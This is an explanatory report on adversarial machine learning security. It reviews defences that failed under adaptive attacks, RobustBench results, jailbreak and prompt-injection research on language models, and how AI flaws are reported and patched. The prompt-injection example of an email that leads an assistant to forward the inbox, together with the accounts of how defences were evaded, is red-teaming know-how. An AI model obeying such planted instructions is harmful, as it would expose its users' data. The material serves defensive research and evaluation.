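|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The test replaced a useful gradient with a poor estimate | Removed the estimate | 0% |
| Second | A rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Added an estimate for that step | 0% |
| Third | A different rounding step had a gradient of zero | Skipped the rounding during the attack | 0% |
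| Fourth | Steps along the gradient raised accuracy, for unknown reasons | Reversed the steps | 4% |

The second result comes from a model that Carlini trained himself because the designers had not released theirs. The designers accepted that the first break reduced robust accuracy to 0%, but Carlini reports that they were unwilling to check the altered pictures from the fourth break.

The original paper already contained warning signs. It reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by half its full range. Such an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. On a set of speech recordings, the model's accuracy rose from 84% without an attack to 96% under one.

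Sabre's designers replied that it filters more strongly when it detects more noise, so attacked inputs could come out cleaner than ordinary ones. That is possible in principle, but it does not explain why accuracy collapsed when Carlini corrected the test. The designers also said they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. The field usually defines an adaptive attack as one designed against the specific defence, so by that definition they had not run one.

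### Re-tests of larger groups of defences

One bad paper is weak evidence about a whole field, especially when a critic chose it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is more systematic. It examined every defence at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed to resist white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on hiding the gradient.

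Some of these designs included an operation, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the operation as normal but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. Other designs altered each picture at random, which changed the gradient each time, so the researchers averaged it over many random draws. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the other.

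The remaining two defences both used adversarial training, in which designers train the model on attacked pictures. One kept 47% accuracy, consistent with its designers' claim. The other kept only 15%, even though the limit on the attacker's changes to the pictures was half as large.

Designers then began to test their defences more seriously, using adaptive attacks. Hardly any did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). But when Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, they got past all of them. Most of the defences added no robustness compared with an undefended or baseline model.

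They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that poorly predicted success, so even a perfect search would have failed.

One of the thirteen, called k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to a picture then make the network's output jump, which leaves no usable gradient, but attacks that do not need one still work.

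Language-model defences have not done better. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and found that stronger adaptive attacks could get past ones that had looked secure in their designers' tests.

These results do not give a failure rate for all defences. Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs to illustrate different ideas, although they reported on every defence they picked. People who re-test defences may also prefer ones that look breakable, and a failed attempt to break a defence is hard to publish. The ICLR study is less open to this objection because it covered a complete group. However, most defences have never been independently tested, and there is little reason to think they are stronger than the ones in these studies.

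### What the best defences achieve

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, makes it possible to judge the field by its best work. It runs each model through AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers the model's score if somebody finds a stronger attack. The table shows how the record on CIFAR-10 has changed for an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

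| Date of paper | Best robust accuracy listed |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

The 2024 model still led the ranking in April 2026. Carlini said in his talk that progress up to 2020 had made him optimistic, and a straight line through the early results would have reached about 90% by then. Instead, the scores levelled off. He said researchers had written "over nine thousand papers in ten years" and made very limited progress on one small problem.

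The comparison with nine thousand papers is a little unfair, since many of them present attacks or use adversarial examples for something else. A score of 100% is also out of reach. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the current record, showed people the 2,629 attacked pictures that its model got wrong. If they would have recognised all the others, their accuracy on the whole set would be about 90%. The study was small, but it suggests that the attack makes some pictures unrecognisable to people too. If the ceiling is 90%, the gain from 65.87% to 73.71% closed about a third of the remaining gap in just under four years, so progress has been slow but has not stopped.

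It has also come with lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on RobustBench with undefended ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% on ordinary pictures, while the best undefended model reached 99.5%. The defended models therefore make about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. This is partly because the best undefended model uses a better network design. Across all 98 defended models, accuracy averaged 12 percentage points below that of the best undefended model, but 7.6 points below that of undefended models with the same or a similar design.

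None of the 98 models is newer than 2024. Perhaps nobody has beaten the record since then, or researchers have lost interest in submitting to the ranking.

People need to check even the results of a standard test. One model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the record, but stronger attacks reduced its score to 73.10%. Another model's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Four defences further down the list score below 2%, and two of them come from papers at leading conferences.

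Researchers also disagree about whether this is the right contest. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple programs can detect AutoAttack's changes almost perfectly, and that results on such small pictures carry over poorly to larger ones. The second finding is a good reason to be cautious about CIFAR-10. The first is a weaker objection, because an attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool it too.

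### Why language models may be harder still

Attacks on images have a clear goal. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models no longer has one. The team, which includes Carlini and Tramèr, retitled the paper *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* when revising it for the ICML conference in 2026. They make three complaints.

Security problems are less clearly defined for language models than for image classifiers. A classifier fails if it calls a cat a dog, but nobody has a formal definition of the harmful output that counts as a failure in a language model. There is also no natural limit on which prompts an attacker may use, because a recipe for a bomb is unacceptable whatever the prompt. Yet some prompts are obviously uninteresting, such as one that contains the harmful text and asks the model to repeat it.

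**They are harder to solve.** Gradients are much less useful for choosing words than for adjusting pixels. Automated attacks such as the one by Zou and colleagues also aim only for an answer that begins with agreement, a rough substitute for the real goal. When Rando and colleagues wrote, people working by hand still found better attacks than programs did. Some defences must also survive an attacker who retrains the model, so a tester has to search possible changes to the weights, which often outnumber the inputs a thousand to one.

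**They are harder to evaluate.** Testers commonly use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even a useless one. If a defence contains a filter that resembles the judge, both will miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will get a nearly perfect score. Testers must also check that the model is still useful, since a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. Companies update their models without notice, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first.

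This argument is strongest for jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues concede that in prompt injection it is often clear whether an attack succeeded, for example by checking whether the assistant sent the email. Their title is also stronger than their text. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved, which is what matters if a single successful attack does serious damage.

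Answering questions after his talk, Carlini said that text might be easier to defend than images because it has far fewer possible inputs. But he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and he thought nobody could do this for a language model. The re-test by Nasr and colleagues has since narrowed that gap by showing that skilled attackers can expose weak language-model defences, though nobody has an equally good way to show that a defence is strong.

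### Proofs, system design and better testing

One reply is that certified defences come with proofs that rule out future attacks as well. The linear classifier with 1,000 inputs and weights of 0.01 or −0.01 shows how such a proof works. Its score for one picture was +0.3. If an attacker may change each input by at most 0.02, she can lower the score by no more than 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.2. The score stays at or above +0.1, so no attack within that limit can change the answer.

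For a neural network, designers calculate a similar limit layer by layer. The limit becomes looser with each layer, so they have to train the network to keep it tight, which makes the network less accurate. RobustBench lists one such model, from 2020, whose accuracy is 44.73% on ordinary pictures. The proof covers 32.24% of the test pictures, and the model gets 32.64% right under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy must lie between those two numbers. The record-holder, at 73.71%, has no such proven lower limit.

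Later certified models have done better than this one, and the proofs are the field's most durable results. But a proof applies only to the threat model it assumes, such as a limit on how much an attacker can change each pixel. Rando and colleagues see little hope of similar guarantees for language models, because nobody can say which prompts the proof should cover.

Another approach is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what it can do. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that practices from systems security could help, since that field also deals with unpredictable faults and programs too large for anyone to understand fully. An email assistant, for example, might draft messages but need its user's approval to send one to a new address. An instruction hidden in an email could still trick the model, but could not by itself send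 the inbox to a stranger.

This avoids much of the problem of definition, because a tester can check whether a message left the account. But constant requests for approval are annoying, and people may start to agree without reading them. This approach also does nothing about jailbreaks in which the text itself is the harm.

Rando and colleagues worry that companies increasingly rely on complicated layers of protection and keep the details secret, which prevents outsiders from testing them properly. This objection is fair for secret filters but applies less to a rule about permissions, which should work even if the attacker knows it.

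The third reply is that researchers now know how to test defences, even if they don't always do it. Carlini and colleagues published a checklist in 2019, and it covered almost everything that went wrong with Sabre. Carlini gave GPT-4 the checklist and images from the Sabre paper, pointed it to particular passages and asked for one thing that looked suspicious. GPT-4 identified both the impossible accuracy and the improvement under attack. Sabre's designers objected that language models make factual errors and should not judge papers, but Carlini had checked the answers himself.

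The reviewers could have found the same problems, so a shortage of people with the right skills probably matters more here than a lack of knowledge. Checklists also have limits. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of a hidden gradient, such as a one-step attack that works better than one with many steps, and warned that the signs might not catch every case, but other researchers began to treat a clean result as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five checks and still seem strong only because its gradient is hidden.

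### Common errors in papers on language models

A result may fail to last for reasons other than poor attacks. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for nine pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security. These were all the relevant papers from 2023 and 2024 at four leading security conferences and four software engineering conferences. Two reviewers read each paper independently and then discussed their differences.

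| Pitfall | Papers where it was clearly present | Papers where it was present, partly present or likely |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the model not given | 53 | 62 |
| Test data may have been in the training data | 15 | 47 |
| Findings from some models applied to others without testing | 14 | 34 |
| Input cut short because it was too long for the model | 14 | 24 |
| One fixed or vague prompt used throughout | 13 | 23 |
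| Model may rely on irrelevant clues | 4 | 22 |
| Training data taken from the internet without safety checks | 3 | 20 |
| Labels from a language model, not checked | 8 | 15 |
| Training on text written by a language model | 10 | at least 10 |

Every paper had at least one of these pitfalls, and the papers themselves discussed only about 16% of the cases. This is less serious than it sounds, because omitting the model's exact version counts as a pitfall, and 62 of the 72 papers omitted it at least in part. Some pitfalls are also hard to avoid, since companies rarely disclose what their training data contains.

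Still, a missing version number can matter a great deal. Evertz and colleagues ran the same 16 types of attack on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one and 16.1% on the other. If a researcher tested the more vulnerable version without a defence and the other version with one, the success rate would fall by more than two-thirds even if the defence did nothing.

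Only 38 of the 72 papers are about the security or safety of language models. The rest use language models as tools, such as for finding bugs in software. In the security and safety papers, about 20% of the possible pitfalls were clearly present, or nearly two per paper. For the other topics, the share ranged from 15% to 28%. Research on attacking and defending language models therefore seems no more careless than research that uses them as tools.

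### AES and HAWK

People who find this discouraging often point to cryptography, where good designs last for decades. The usual example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US government adopted in 2001 and now protects a large share of the world's data. Trying every key of the 128-bit version would take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 11 trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

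AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten in the 128-bit version, and cryptographers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer rounds. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model sped up attacks on a reduced version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack covers seven of the ten rounds and is impractical even against that reduced version. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that neither this result nor the model's other discovery affects any system in use.

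The other discovery was more damaging. HAWK was a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, and NIST was considering it as a future standard. Experts had examined it for years. The model found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with little human guidance. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* describes the attack as a new combination of known techniques that cut HAWK's effective strength by about half. Estimates in The Hacker News (2026) show a smaller reduction. For three sizes of HAWK, the work needed fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². The exponents, the usual measure of strength, fell by 28% to 41%. The size of the mathematical problem that an attacker has to solve did fall by about half.

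Even so, the attack on the middle size now needed about four trillion times less computation. It would still be far beyond any computer, but the design no longer offered the security its designers had promised. They could have doubled the size of the keys, but HAWK would then have been less efficient than its competitors.

HAWK shows that new designs fail in cryptography too. Researchers broke an earlier candidate for the same family of standards in about an hour on a laptop, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says*. AES is cryptography's best survivor rather than a typical design, so it is fairer to compare it with adversarial training than with an average defence for machine learning, and to compare HAWK with Sabre.

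HAWK and Sabre differ in what happened after the attack. HAWK's designers had claimed that an attack would take a specific number of steps, so everyone could agree that a much lower number was a break. They helped to verify the result and withdrew the design before anyone depended on it. Sabre went through four versions of its code while its designers and Carlini disagreed about what an adaptive attack was. That disagreement is better evidence of immaturity than the failure itself. But Sabre may be an unusually bad case, because when Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, the designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked.

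AES and adversarial training have both lasted, but AES protects more. The adversarially trained model that kept 47% accuracy under attack in 2018 now scores 44% on RobustBench, a small loss after years of stronger attacks. Nobody has a practical attack on AES, whereas an attacker with an ordinary computer can make even the top model on RobustBench misclassify more than a quarter of the test pictures, using a few hundred steps for each. With ten random pictures to choose from, the attacker has about a 95% chance of fooling the model at least once (1 − 0.737¹⁰).

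Some of this gap comes from the nature of the problem rather than the immaturity of the field. A cryptographer decides what a cipher computes, and can make attacks harder by adding rounds or lengthening the key, which slows the cipher only modestly. The designer of an image classifier has to match human judgements that nobody can write down as a formula, and every known way to make the classifier more robust also makes it less accurate or gives only limited protection. Another twenty years of research might not produce an image classifier that resists attack as well as AES does.

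AI may also make survival a less reliable guide in both fields, because a cipher or neural-network defence that withstood years of human attention may not withstand a few days of attack by AI. In July 2026 five AI models attempted CryptanalysisBench, a collection of 191 code-breaking tasks, and each broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes, according to The Hacker News. Checking such results is becoming the slow part. Two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to be confident that one of the company's attacks was correct.

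Most ordinary software does not meet cryptography's standard either. Its makers expect people to keep finding flaws, and its security depends largely on how quickly the makers can fix them.

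## How software flaws are handled, and what AI security has in place of that system

Makers of ordinary software can repair flaws quickly because the people who find them, fix them and install the patches follow a shared routine. AI security has adopted only the first part of this routine. Someone who finds a way to attack a model can usually report it to the larger developers, but there is no well-kept register that numbers such attacks, no common scale for their severity and no reliable way to fix them inside the model. However, many flaws in AI products are in the ordinary code around the model, and the existing system works for those.

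### A memory error and a prompt injection

In May 2026 Microsoft patched a buffer overflow in Netlogon, a part of Windows that handles logins on company networks. In a buffer overflow, a program copies data into a space in memory that is too small for it. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which can include the address of the instruction the program will run next. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can therefore make the program run her own code. According to the security company Rapid7 (2026), an attacker who did this to Netlogon would gain full control of a domain controller, the server that decides who may log in to the network.

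For comparison, suppose an assistant uses a language model to read its user's email. A researcher sends the user an email containing an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the assistant follows it in 30 of 100 attempts.

The two flaws differ least in how people find them. A tester can send a server malformed data until it crashes, or reword an instruction until an AI assistant obeys. The crash helps her find the faulty code, but she learns little from the successful instruction about why it worked or which others would.

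Flaws in the assistant are harder to report. Anyone who finds a flaw in Netlogon reports it to Microsoft. A flaw in the assistant may concern both the company that built it and the one that trained the model, and the same message may also work on other companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. A researcher who wants to warn five companies may therefore have to find and fill in five forms. Developers also said they need to know the model's exact version and the website or product through which the researcher used it, but most forms have a fixed field only for the model's name.

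The next step is to give the flaw a number. The Netlogon flaw is CVE-2026-41089, which an administrator can look up to see whether her version of Windows is affected. The assistant's maker could get a CVE number for its flaw too, as happened in 2019 with the email filter that researchers copied. The weakness behind the flaw is harder to number, because language models in general are prone to obey instructions in the text they read. A number for this weakness would apply to nearly every version of every assistant, so an administrator could not use it to decide which ones to update.

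The Netlogon flaw also has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is based on factors such as whether an attacker needs a password. Some companies have written their own severity scales for AI flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examines the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and describes four that have such a scale. Microsoft's is a table of common types of flaw, while Google estimates the impact and probability of an attack. A "high" rating from one company may therefore not match a "high" from another.

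CVSS scores have also become less independent. In April 2026 NIST stopped routinely adding its own score to CVE entries, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). Many flaws now have only the score from the organisation that assigned their CVE number, which may be the company that made the faulty product.

Microsoft released the Netlogon patch before it knew of any attack or public description of the flaw, which is the goal of coordinated disclosure. Administrators still had to install it, and for the most urgent flaws they may have little time. In November 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, because attackers were already exploiting it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the notes for the repaired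 version credit the researcher who reported the flaw. The maker of an online assistant can instead update it for all users at once, but has difficulty finding a repair that works.

### Why developers cannot patch a model like code

The usual fix for a buffer overflow is to check the length of the data before copying it. The check takes a few lines of code, stops every input that is too long and doesn't change the rest of the program.

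A model's behaviour depends on all its weights together, so it has no such line to correct. The problem appears even in the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, where the attacker changed the answer to "no" by lowering one picture's score from +0.3 to −0.2. The designer could correct that answer by adding 0.25 to every score, which would raise the altered picture's score to +0.05. But every picture correctly given a "no" with a score between −0.25 and 0 would then get a "yes". The attack would also still work on any picture that originally scored between 0 and +0.25.

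Retraining a neural network changes many weights at once, so the side effects are harder to predict. Image classifiers defended against attacks, for instance, tend to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Similarly, an assistant retrained to ignore instructions in emails might start to ignore a colleague's request that its user had asked it to carry out. The developer would have to retest the assistant on its other tasks as well as against the attack.

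Repairs to a language model are harder to check than repairs to ordinary software. Once programmers have fixed a buffer overflow, a tester can send the input that caused it and see the program reject it. But a language model usually picks each word at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so an attack that fails once after a repair may still succeed the next time.

Suppose instead that a developer retrains the assistant's model, and the researcher's message then fails 100 times in a row. The true success rate may be zero, but it could also be 3%, because a message with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰). An attacker who sent such a message to 100 users would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one inbox. Ruling out a success rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 straight failures. Those attempts would still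 test only one wording, and the attacker can try others.

Some companies refuse reports for these reasons. Piao and colleagues found five that excluded certain AI flaws because researchers could not reproduce them reliably, and two that excluded them because no patch was possible. OpenAI stated in its policy that such flaws "cannot be fixed directly". Unreliable reproduction alone is a poor reason to reject a report. An attack that steals an inbox three times in ten is serious, and makers of ordinary software accept reports of flaws that appear occasionally, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two operations.

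A company can often limit the damage from a prompt injection by changing the code around the model, for example by requiring the user's approval for emails to new addresses. Testers can check such a rule as they would any other software. Some companies treat prompt injections as flaws to fix. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run any code through its agent, and published a security advisory about it.

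### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues took their 264 companies from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for nine AI categories. They looked for reporting policies on the companies' websites, through search engines and on platforms that run bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay people who report flaws. About 40% of the companies ran such a programme, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel, and 36% had no channel.

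| Position on reports of AI flaws, 2025 | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explained how they handle them | 46 | 17% |
| Accepted reports of flaws but did not mention AI | 115 | 44% |
| Had no reporting channel for any flaw | 96 | 36% |
| Refused reports of AI flaws | 7 | 3% |

The study combines the last two groups into a "restrictive" 39%, which makes refusal sound more common than it is. Only seven companies refused AI reports, and one of them described this as temporary. The rest of the 39% had no reporting channel.

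A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still act on reports of them. Cursor's policy did not mention them, yet the company had patched one. Another 49 companies with no mention of AI flaws in their policies used a bounty platform whose form includes categories for them. A researcher could submit a report there, but without knowing whether the company would accept it.

The 17%, on the other hand, is generous, because only nine of those 46 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, gave researchers detailed guidance. Another 29 added AI products or types of attack to their existing lists with little explanation. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, only directed people to a separate channel that paid no rewards.

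The companies that train the models did much better than average. Only 8% of them had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science platforms. But AI vendors as a whole still lagged behind large companies in general. The study found that 40% of AI vendors had bug bounty programmes, and it cites a figure of 72% for the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. Many AI vendors are young, so some of this gap may close as they grow.

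Companies also differ on which AI flaws count. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the main types.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| False statements ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

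These numbers are very small for 264 companies. The study reports that 71% of the policies that mention prompt injection accept it, but that is only 10 of 14 policies.

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the session of the user who tries them and because preventing them completely may be impossible. The first reason makes sense if security means protecting users from outsiders, but it is less convincing if a jailbreak helps someone harm a third person. Anthropic, by contrast, expanded its bounty programme to find jailbreaks and improve its safeguards.

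The policies are changing quickly. The earliest mention of AI the study found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded it, and 70% of the mentions date from 2023 and 2024. Some early dates are doubtful. For example, the study dates the acceptance of "prompt injection" reports by Asana, a maker of office software, to 2020, two years before Willison named it. The data end in August 2025, so more companies may have clear policies now.

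### Ordinary flaws in AI products

The policies are most consistent about familiar kinds of harm, such as a stranger reading a customer's data. This supports the view that AI flaws need no special system. A company should fix a flaw that lets an attacker steal customer records, whether the attack uses SQL injection or prompt injection, and its existing policy probably covers both.

In many cases the flaw is in the software around the model, not in the model itself. CISA's *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of November 24, 2025* (2025) lists one such flaw in HexStrike AI, a server that lets AI models run security tools. On a command line, a semicolon ends one command and starts another. The server did not check for this, so an attacker could begin an input with a semicolon and add her own command, which the server would usually run with full control of the machine. The flaw has the number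 CVE-2025-35028, a severity score of 9.1 and a description that identifies the affected code. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent this kind of mistake, and they can fix this one without changing any model.

Piao and colleagues suggest that most companies take this view, because 82% have no policy specifically for AI flaws. That is weak evidence, since more than two-fifths of those companies have no policy for any flaw. The view is right about reporting, because a researcher who can show that data leaked does not need a new category for it. It helps less with repair, because a company may classify a prompt injection as an ordinary data leak and still have no equivalent of the length check that stops a buffer overflow.

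### What the registers count

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found 40 vulnerabilities in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), whose name suggests an AI counterpart of the CVE list. Thirteen were from 2022, 27 from 2023 and none from later years. The database also had ten reports of specific cases, the latest two from 2025. The CVE list grew by 100,222 entries between January and 13 November 2026, according to a count by the security company VulnCheck cited in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another count, a day later, was 97,664. Either figure is about twice the total for all of 2025, which was between 48,000 and 50,000, depending on the count.

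This does not mean that ordinary software has 2,500 times as many flaws as AI. AVID relies on contributors to submit entries, whereas many companies number the flaws in their own products for the CVE list. AVID also covers bias and poor performance, not just security. One of its 2025 reports concerns a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The model's rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" changed with the country, which is a bias but not the result of an attack. The CVE total, meanwhile, includes some AI security flaws, such as the one in HexStrike.

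The CVE total can double without software becoming less safe, because it also depends on how hard people look for flaws. VulnCheck attributes most of this year's growth to people searching with AI. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) explains that part of the growth is only record-keeping, because VulnCheck and GitHub have been adding old flaws. Most entries never lead to an attack. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, while CISA's list of exploited flaws includes only about 200 of the year's first 95,000, or 0.2%.

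AVID's small total does show that researchers do not routinely register attacks on models. AVID added no vulnerabilities after 2023, although Iyer and colleagues counted 2,521 distinct attacks on language models in papers up to mid-2026. The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but it records harm, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, whether or not an attacker was involved.

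A register that took in more AI flaws would need people to run it, and the software system already has too few. Staff at NIST's National Vulnerability Database add details to CVE entries, such as which products a flaw affects. They processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have prioritized flaws that attackers are exploiting and flaws in critical software or software the federal government uses. The CVE list also almost lost its federal funding in 2025.

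Volunteers are struggling too. The developers of curl, a free program for transferring files, closed their bounty programme in January 2026 because AI-written reports were overwhelming them, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). The system that people hold up as a model for AI security handles a flaw such as the one in Netlogon well, but it can no longer give every flaw that much attention.

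### Shared vocabularies and a common form

AI security has several shared catalogues of attacks. One of them, MITRE ATLAS, dates from 2020 and describes attackers' goals and methods. Krawczyk and colleagues consider it more suitable for daily defence than the other frameworks they reviewed, because companies can combine it with the threat data they already use. MITRE also accepts incident reports on a form with 53 fields.

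OWASP, a non-profit group known for its list of common flaws in web applications, published a similar top ten for language models in 2023. Prompt injection ranked first in both that list and the 2025 revision. The bug bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have built the list into their reporting categories.

NIST published its taxonomy, AI 100-2, in January 2024 and a revised edition in March 2025. It classifies attacks and also covers the known defences and their limits. It is the most useful of the three for researchers who need precise terms.

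These catalogues describe types of attack, so their closest counterpart in software security is the Common Weakness Enumeration, which lists types of mistake, such as buffer overflows. An administrator who reads that prompt injection is the greatest risk still does not know whether her company's assistant is vulnerable or whether the latest update helped. The catalogues overlap only partly, as do the categories on different reporting forms, so a report written for one organisation may not fit another's records.

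Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a reporting form released in June 2026, to deal with that problem. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether the case involves sexual images of children. The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the case involves such images, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

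The form has up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory. It produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' computers can read. The person reporting the flaw can download the file or have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, public agencies and databases, so the researcher who wanted to warn five companies would fill in one form instead of five. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations agreed to connect their own systems to the form.

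FLARE-AI makes it easier to send a report but does not oblige anyone to answer it, give the flaw an identifying number or fix it. Its designers tried early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether people report more flaws or companies fix them sooner. Easier reporting could also bring more poor reports, which the developers of curl complained about.

Longpre and colleagues write that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" reporting for software. This is roughly fair in years, since software has had a common register of flaws since 1999. But AI companies can catch up faster than that by copying forms, deadlines and bounty programmes that already exist. They have much less to copy for repairing models, which is the harder problem.

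### What insiders find missing

For *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts what AI security most needs. After interviews, 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored proposals for importance at a workshop, and another seven judged how hard each would be to carry out. The agenda ranks the proposals by cost-effectiveness, based on these judgements and how much work is already under way.

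Several of the agenda's authors have a financial interest in its conclusions. Three work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits the security of AI systems, and two of them founded it and own part of it. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The agenda acknowledges that its recommendations could expand the market for both companies. RAND, the non-profit research institute that worked on the agenda with Irregular, had independent reviewers check it for bias. Another author works for Palo Alto Networks, a large seller of security products.

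Many of the proposals would give AI security what software security already has in some form. In the ranking by cost-effectiveness, a collection of trusted tools and guidance came first, incident response plans third, sharing information about incidents sixth, security standards seventh and a common vocabulary ninth. Information sharing ranked second on the separate list for importance.

When Microsoft publishes a patch, administrators know to install it. After an attack on an AI model, its developer might have to return to an earlier version of the weights, stop further training, cut off some customers or restrict what an agent can do. Any of these could disrupt other companies' products, so somebody needs the authority to decide quickly. According to Gekker and colleagues, existing incident response plans cover data leaks reasonably well but mostly leave out stolen models, tampered models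 and adversarial inputs.

The proposal for common terms has a similar practical purpose. "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attack, but some people use it for the effects of AI on national security, so officials and researchers may agree on a priority without meaning the same thing. The agenda also warns against fixing the terms too early, since some disagreements over words reflect real differences of opinion.

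The authors' interests matter more for some proposals than for others. Specifications for red-team testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness, but Irregular sells such testing, so this ranking deserves somewhat less weight. The need for shared incident reports and common terms is more credible, because Longpre and colleagues found similar gaps when they compared reporting forms. Fourteen people is also a small group, and the agenda concentrates on the most advanced AI systems, so its priorities may not suit a hospital or bank that buys its models.

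Gekker and colleagues recommend adapting established security practices and inventing new ones only where AI requires it. AI may require flaws to be handled faster because, as they point out, companies replace their models so often that a vulnerability found today may no longer matter in a few months. Models will probably remain vulnerable to prompt injection after any particular message that exploits it stops working, so a quick warning to other developers may do more good than a permanent entry in a register like the CVE list.

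## What companies know and do about attacks on their models

Companies have been slow to defend their models. In studies published between 2020 and 2023, most practitioners had no defences, and many had never heard of attacks on machine learning. More organisations now check the security of AI tools before using them, although surveys give little detail about these checks. Researchers are partly to blame, because much of their work concerned attacks that criminals rarely used. Language models have changed this because attackers can easily manipulate them by writing to them.

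### Interviews with practitioners, 2020 to 2023

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one the team, all from Microsoft, spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their models. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28, apparently by including three government bodies that did not answer properly.)

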